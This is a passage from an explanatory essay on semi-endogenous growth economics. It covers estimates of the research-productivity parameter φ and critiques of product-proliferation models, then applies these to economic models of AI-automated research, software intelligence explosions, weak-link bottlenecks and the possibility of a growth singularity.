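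In the second step, firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship did not weaken over time. Only the part of growth not explained by a firm's own patents fell. Fort and colleagues suggest this may be partly because firms now gain less from other firms' ideas, and they list regulation and market structure among the other things that affect growth.

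These results don't necessarily contradict those of Bloom and colleagues, because Fort and colleagues count new ideas per unit of research, while Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per unit of research. In Jones's equation, the two can move in opposite directions. If φ is 0.5 and the stock of knowledge quadruples, each researcher makes twice as many discoveries a year, but each discovery is a quarter as large relative to the stock, so growth per researcher halves. If patents are a good count of ideas, rising patents per researcher are evidence against a negative φ, but they are compatible with any φ between 0 and 1. The papers conflict only if a typical patent raises productivity by a fixed percentage, as a step on the quality ladder does in Grossman and Helpman's model.

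Patents are also an imperfect measure of new ideas, partly because firms keep many inventions secret. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas could matter more for growth than patented ones and could be getting scarcer. They find that patents predict growth as well as they used to, which partly addresses the problem by making it less likely that firms are patenting more trivial inventions.

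### The cost of variety

The economist Philip Trammell criticizes the product proliferation explanation on different grounds in *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026). If growth is slow because researchers are spread over too many products, a society could grow faster by making fewer products. In the earlier example, closing half of the million product lines and moving their researchers to the other half would raise quality growth from 2 to 4 percent a year. Consumers would lose variety at once, but in the standard models, having enough of the remaining goods can make up for the loss, and faster growth would soon provide enough. Trammell calculates that permanently cutting variety to early modern levels would be worth as much as a roughly 100-fold rise in the level of income.

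Trammell considers this implausible. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a summary of an earlier version of the argument, he notes that any country, or even a single firm or philanthropic organization, could have tried the policy at any time. A government would have to pay for the research, since firms would no longer win a monopoly by launching something new, but that is a small obstacle compared with the size of the gain.

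The models can avoid the conclusion if research on each product has severely diminishing returns. Doubling the number of engineers on one product would then barely speed up its improvement, so cutting variety would gain little. Young's model has this feature, and Trammell finds the basic idea reasonable, since no team could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Aghion and colleagues, who credit Trammell and Jones with pointing out the problem, put an upper limit on how fast a firm can improve its product. But Trammell argues that returns would have to diminish more steeply than the evidence suggests they do. The assumption also leaves little for product proliferation to explain. If extra researchers can hardly speed up progress on any product, a larger population would not make growth much faster even if the number of products stayed the same.

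Trammell's best guess is that most, but not all, of the fall in progress per unit of research happened because discoveries became harder to make. He mentions two other possible causes that are part of neither theory. Dinopoulos and Constantinos Syropoulos proposed in 2007 that a larger economy also puts more effort into rent-seeking, which offsets its greater capacity for research. The entrepreneur Patrick Collison suggested in 2019 that red tape and cultural changes have made researchers less productive. If Collison is right, part of the decline is reversible, and estimates of φ based on attributing all of it to the growing stock of knowledge are too low.

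## How models of AI-driven growth use the result

Jones's model implies that growth will slow once the research workforce can grow no faster than the population, provided that people do all the research. Researchers who study artificial intelligence use the same equation to show how growth could speed up if machines can do research too. The supply of researchers can then grow with technology or with output, so each advance increases the amount of research that goes into the next one.

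Economists had already described this kind of feedback in human history. Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that better technology once fed more people, and that a larger population then produced more ideas. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) summarizes Kremer's finding that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. The feedback weakened around 1900, when families in richer countries started having fewer children. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) count the early acceleration as evidence for semi-endogenous growth models, though they acknowledge disputes about how well these models fit the distant past and how reliable the data are.

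### Software that improves itself

The simplest AI version has software improving itself on a fixed stock of computer chips. Let A be the efficiency of the software, measured by how many automated researchers a given set of chips can run. If A doubles, the same chips run twice as many researchers. Research input is therefore L_A = C·A, where C is the fixed amount of computing power, and Jones's equation becomes

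Ȧ = δ(C·A)^λ·A^φ = δC^λ·A^(φ+λ)

Dividing by A shows that the growth rate is proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). If φ + λ is greater than 1, growth is explosive, meaning that its rate rises without limit as the software improves. In this equation, explosive growth also leads to a singularity, where A reaches infinity at a finite date. The condition φ + λ > 1 is equivalent to the returns ratio, λ/(1−φ), exceeding 1.

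The table compares human and automated researchers when λ is 1. It assumes that the human research workforce grows by 1 percent a year and that the first doubling of software efficiency after automation takes 12 months.

| φ | Returns ratio | Growth with human researchers | Length of successive doublings with automated researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 percent a year | 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, reaching infinity after 3.4 years |
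| 0 | 1 | 1 percent a year | always 12 months |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 percent a year | 12, 24, 48 and 96 months |

All three values pass the 1995 test, because each allows constant growth while the number of human researchers rises exponentially. Jones's charts are evidence against φ = 1, but for self-improving software the threshold is φ = 0, and the charts alone don't show whether φ is above or below it.

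Growth rates from the period can also illustrate the size of the returns ratio, though Jones did not make this calculation. When technology grows at a constant rate, the ratio equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research input. Between 1950 and the late 1980s, the US research workforce grew by about 4.2 percent a year and income per person by about 1.9 percent. If income per person tracks technology, the ratio is roughly 0.45. With a ratio that low, progress in self-improving software would soon slow down.

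However, an economy-wide figure averages over very different fields, and AI software may be far from the average. In computer chips, for example, the number of researchers behind Moore's Law rose 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. If the number of components on a chip doubled every two years for four decades, it doubled 20 times, so the ratio for chips is nearly 5. Ideas in a field can therefore become much harder to find while the ratio stays far above 1.

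### Machines that also build machines

Growth explodes much more easily if machines produce goods as well as doing research. Machines then take the place of L_Y in the production function, and output becomes

Y = A^α·K

This is an AK model in which output per unit of capital, A^α, rises with technology. In the earlier AK example, an economy that invested 20 percent of its output grew at 2 percent a year. If technology doubles output per unit of capital, the capital stock grows at 8 percent a year, and after a second doubling it grows at 20 percent. Some of the extra machines do research, so A rises faster too. Growth explodes for any φ below 1, although a very negative φ delays the explosion.

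A fixed input, such as land or a limited energy supply, could prevent explosive growth. Doubling the number of machines would then less than double output, so the exponent on K would be below 1. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth still explodes if this exponent and the returns ratio add up to more than 1. They use a ratio of 0.32, which Bloom and colleagues estimated for US TFP. This is close to the illustration above, since a ratio of 0.45 for A corresponds to 0.3 for TFP if α is two thirds. With a ratio of 0.32, growth explodes if the exponent on machines is above 0.68, which means that doubling the machines alone raises output by more than about 60 percent. The same economy-wide ratio implies that growth fades when software improves itself on fixed hardware, but can explode when machines also build more machines.

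Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate that growth could exceed 30 percent a year without any new ideas, because companies could build AI workers much faster than a human population can grow. If an AI worker cost $15,000, investing about 20 percent of output would be enough to reach that rate. Predictions of very fast growth therefore don't all depend on φ. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even, citing obstacles such as regulation and shortages of land, energy and capital.

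### Estimating the ratio for AI software

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the returns ratio for software from the past work of human researchers. The ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubled for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The most relevant estimate comes from image recognition, where the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The research group Epoch AI compared this with growth in the number of researchers in the field and estimated a ratio of 1.4, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

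Forethought then adjusts these figures by judgement. The figures leave out some kinds of progress, such as better prompting and entirely new abilities, and including these raises the best guess to between 1 and 4. But researchers also had more and more chips for experiments during those years, which may explain some of the gains. With hardware fixed, the best guess falls to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both fading and explosive growth.

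Growth could be very fast for a time even while it is slowing. In an example from Forethought, the ratio is 0.7 and software is doubling every month when AI takes over the research. Each doubling then takes 35 percent longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in less than a year.

Newer estimates leave open whether the ratio is above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research, but the 90 percent intervals for two of the fields include values below 1. If the ratio stayed at the central estimates and nothing else interfered, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

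The average values behind that calculation are λ = 1.40 and φ = −0.01. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies discoveries by more than 2.6. Jones expected duplicated work to keep λ at 1 or below. The estimates may be too high because they attribute to researchers some gains that came from the growing supply of chips, a bias that Chan and colleagues warn about. With λ at 1 and the same φ, the ratio would be 0.99, almost exactly on the dividing line.

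In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) drops the assumption that AI can already do every research task. Greater efficiency lets the same chips run more automated researchers, but progress still has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks. Greater capability lets AI do more of the tasks, but the same chips have to cover more work. Growth explodes only if the ratios for efficiency and capability are both above 1. Tadepalli estimates a ratio of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent range 0.45 to 2.52). Growth exploded in 49 percent of his simulations.

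### How far unautomated work slows growth

These estimates cover only software, but better software could also speed up research in other sectors and raise the economic output that funds research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors with these links. In a simulation based on recent AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years.

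Growth can explode in a network of feedback loops even if no single loop is strong enough. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a version in which the strengths of the loops add up. For example, if self-improving software contributes 0.8 and spending AI revenue on more chips and data contributes 0.3, the total is 1.1 and progress keeps accelerating.

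Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find a much slower acceleration because they assume that more of one task can't easily make up for less of another. The tasks that improve slowest, which they call weak links, then hold back output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of desktop computers, which have 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s but haven't made their users 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

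Jones and Tonetti calculate that, under their assumptions, GDP would rise by at most about 2 percent if AI became infinitely good at everything that software now does, which is about 2 percent of the economy. If AI became infinitely good at half of the work that people are now paid for, GDP would rise by just under a fifth.

Their full model applies Jones's equation to the whole economy, with λ = 1 and φ = −2, so the returns ratio is one third. They run it once with machines improving at the historical rate for US private business, and once with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer sector. In both baseline runs, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

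| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer sector |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement of machines at a task, compared with people | 3.6 points faster | 9.5 points faster |
| Initial growth of income per person | 2 percent a year | 4.2 percent a year |
| Later growth | 2.5 percent in 2075 | almost 10 percent in 2040 |
| Overall strength of the feedback | 0.95 | 2.06 |
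| Eventual outcome | growth of 19 percent a year | infinite income around 2060 |

Growth explodes if the overall strength of the feedback is above 1. Jones and Tonetti calculate this strength by multiplying the returns ratio by a second factor, which depends on how much new ideas improve machines and on capital's share of income. That factor is about 2.9 for private business and 6.2 for the computer sector, so the same pessimistic φ can produce either steady or explosive growth.

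In the private business version, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. But for the next 75 years, growth looks the same as it would if machines eventually took over every task.

Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary, and one of the main inputs is very uncertain. They asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines were doing in each year, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, their lower estimate of how much faster machines improve in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

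Davidson and colleagues also consider bottlenecks and find that growth still explodes if automation spreads quickly enough. This fits the computer-sector results, where faster automation is enough to produce a singularity despite the weak links. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks, and a better estimate of φ would not settle that question.

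### Explosive growth without a singularity

Ord argues that a singularity is harder to reach than Jones's equation suggests, because the equation treats the feedback as instantaneous. Developers have to design and train each AI system before it can help build the next, and this can take months. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite improvement, so the total improvement by that date must also be finite, however large the individual improvements become.

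Growth can be explosive without a singularity. If AI improves by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the month after, and so on, its growth rate rises without limit, but its level is finite at every date. A singularity requires rounds of improvement to shorten quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite period. For example, if the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into four years.

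Ord thinks the rounds of AI improvement will more likely reach a minimum length. If each round then improves AI by the same percentage, growth will settle at a fast but constant rate until AI approaches an upper limit. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes a related argument about limits on how much research can usefully be done at once.

These objections matter most for the end of the process. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literally infinite progress, and notes that a model with a singularity can still describe much of the rise well. A forecast of a singularity within six years could therefore correctly predict several years of rapid acceleration even if progress never becomes infinite.

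### If research spreads over more products

The models described so far all adopt Jones's explanation for the 1995 result, that discoveries get harder as knowledge accumulates. Philip Trammell worries that people who study advanced AI rely too much on this explanation. He suspects this is partly an accident, because Jones, its main proponent, has also long been interested in AI. Many growth economists prefer the product proliferation models, so Trammell looked at what those models imply about automation.

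The answer depends on how the models avoid the conclusion that society could grow much faster by making fewer products. One way is to assume no product can improve faster than some maximum rate, however many researchers work on it. If machines do all the work, growth is still explosive, because machines build more machines and steadily get better at it. But growth accelerates slowly and never reaches a singularity. If output per unit of capital in the earlier example can't grow faster than 2 percent a year, the capital stock's growth rate would take about 35 years to rise from 2 to 8 percent, and another 35 to reach 20 percent.

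The alternative is to accept that economies have wasted most of their research on unnecessary variety. Automated researchers could then produce explosive growth just by coordinating better and concentrating on fewer products, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of several generations ago. Trammell considers this alternative much less plausible.

### Automated research at Anthropic

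AI already does part of the research at the companies that develop it. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, according to which AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Chan and colleagues note that much of the data needed to judge whether progress will keep accelerating exists only inside such companies.

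These figures suggest that AI already adds to research input, but they do not measure φ, and evidence that progress had sped up would not measure it either. In Jones's equation with λ at 1, doubling research input immediately doubles the growth rate, whether φ is 0.5 or −1. The value of φ affects growth afterwards, as accumulated improvements make further ones easier or harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues explain that to estimate the returns ratio, researchers need to know how fast research input is growing as well as how fast AI is improving. At an AI company, this input includes staff, chips used for experiments and chips that run AI models doing research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the chips used to run those models.

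Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation from the available data in September 2026. For AI progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips, each one-point rise in an index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on how much AI companies say the technology helps their engineers, they estimate that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents is about 9 percent, and they think it has recently been rising.
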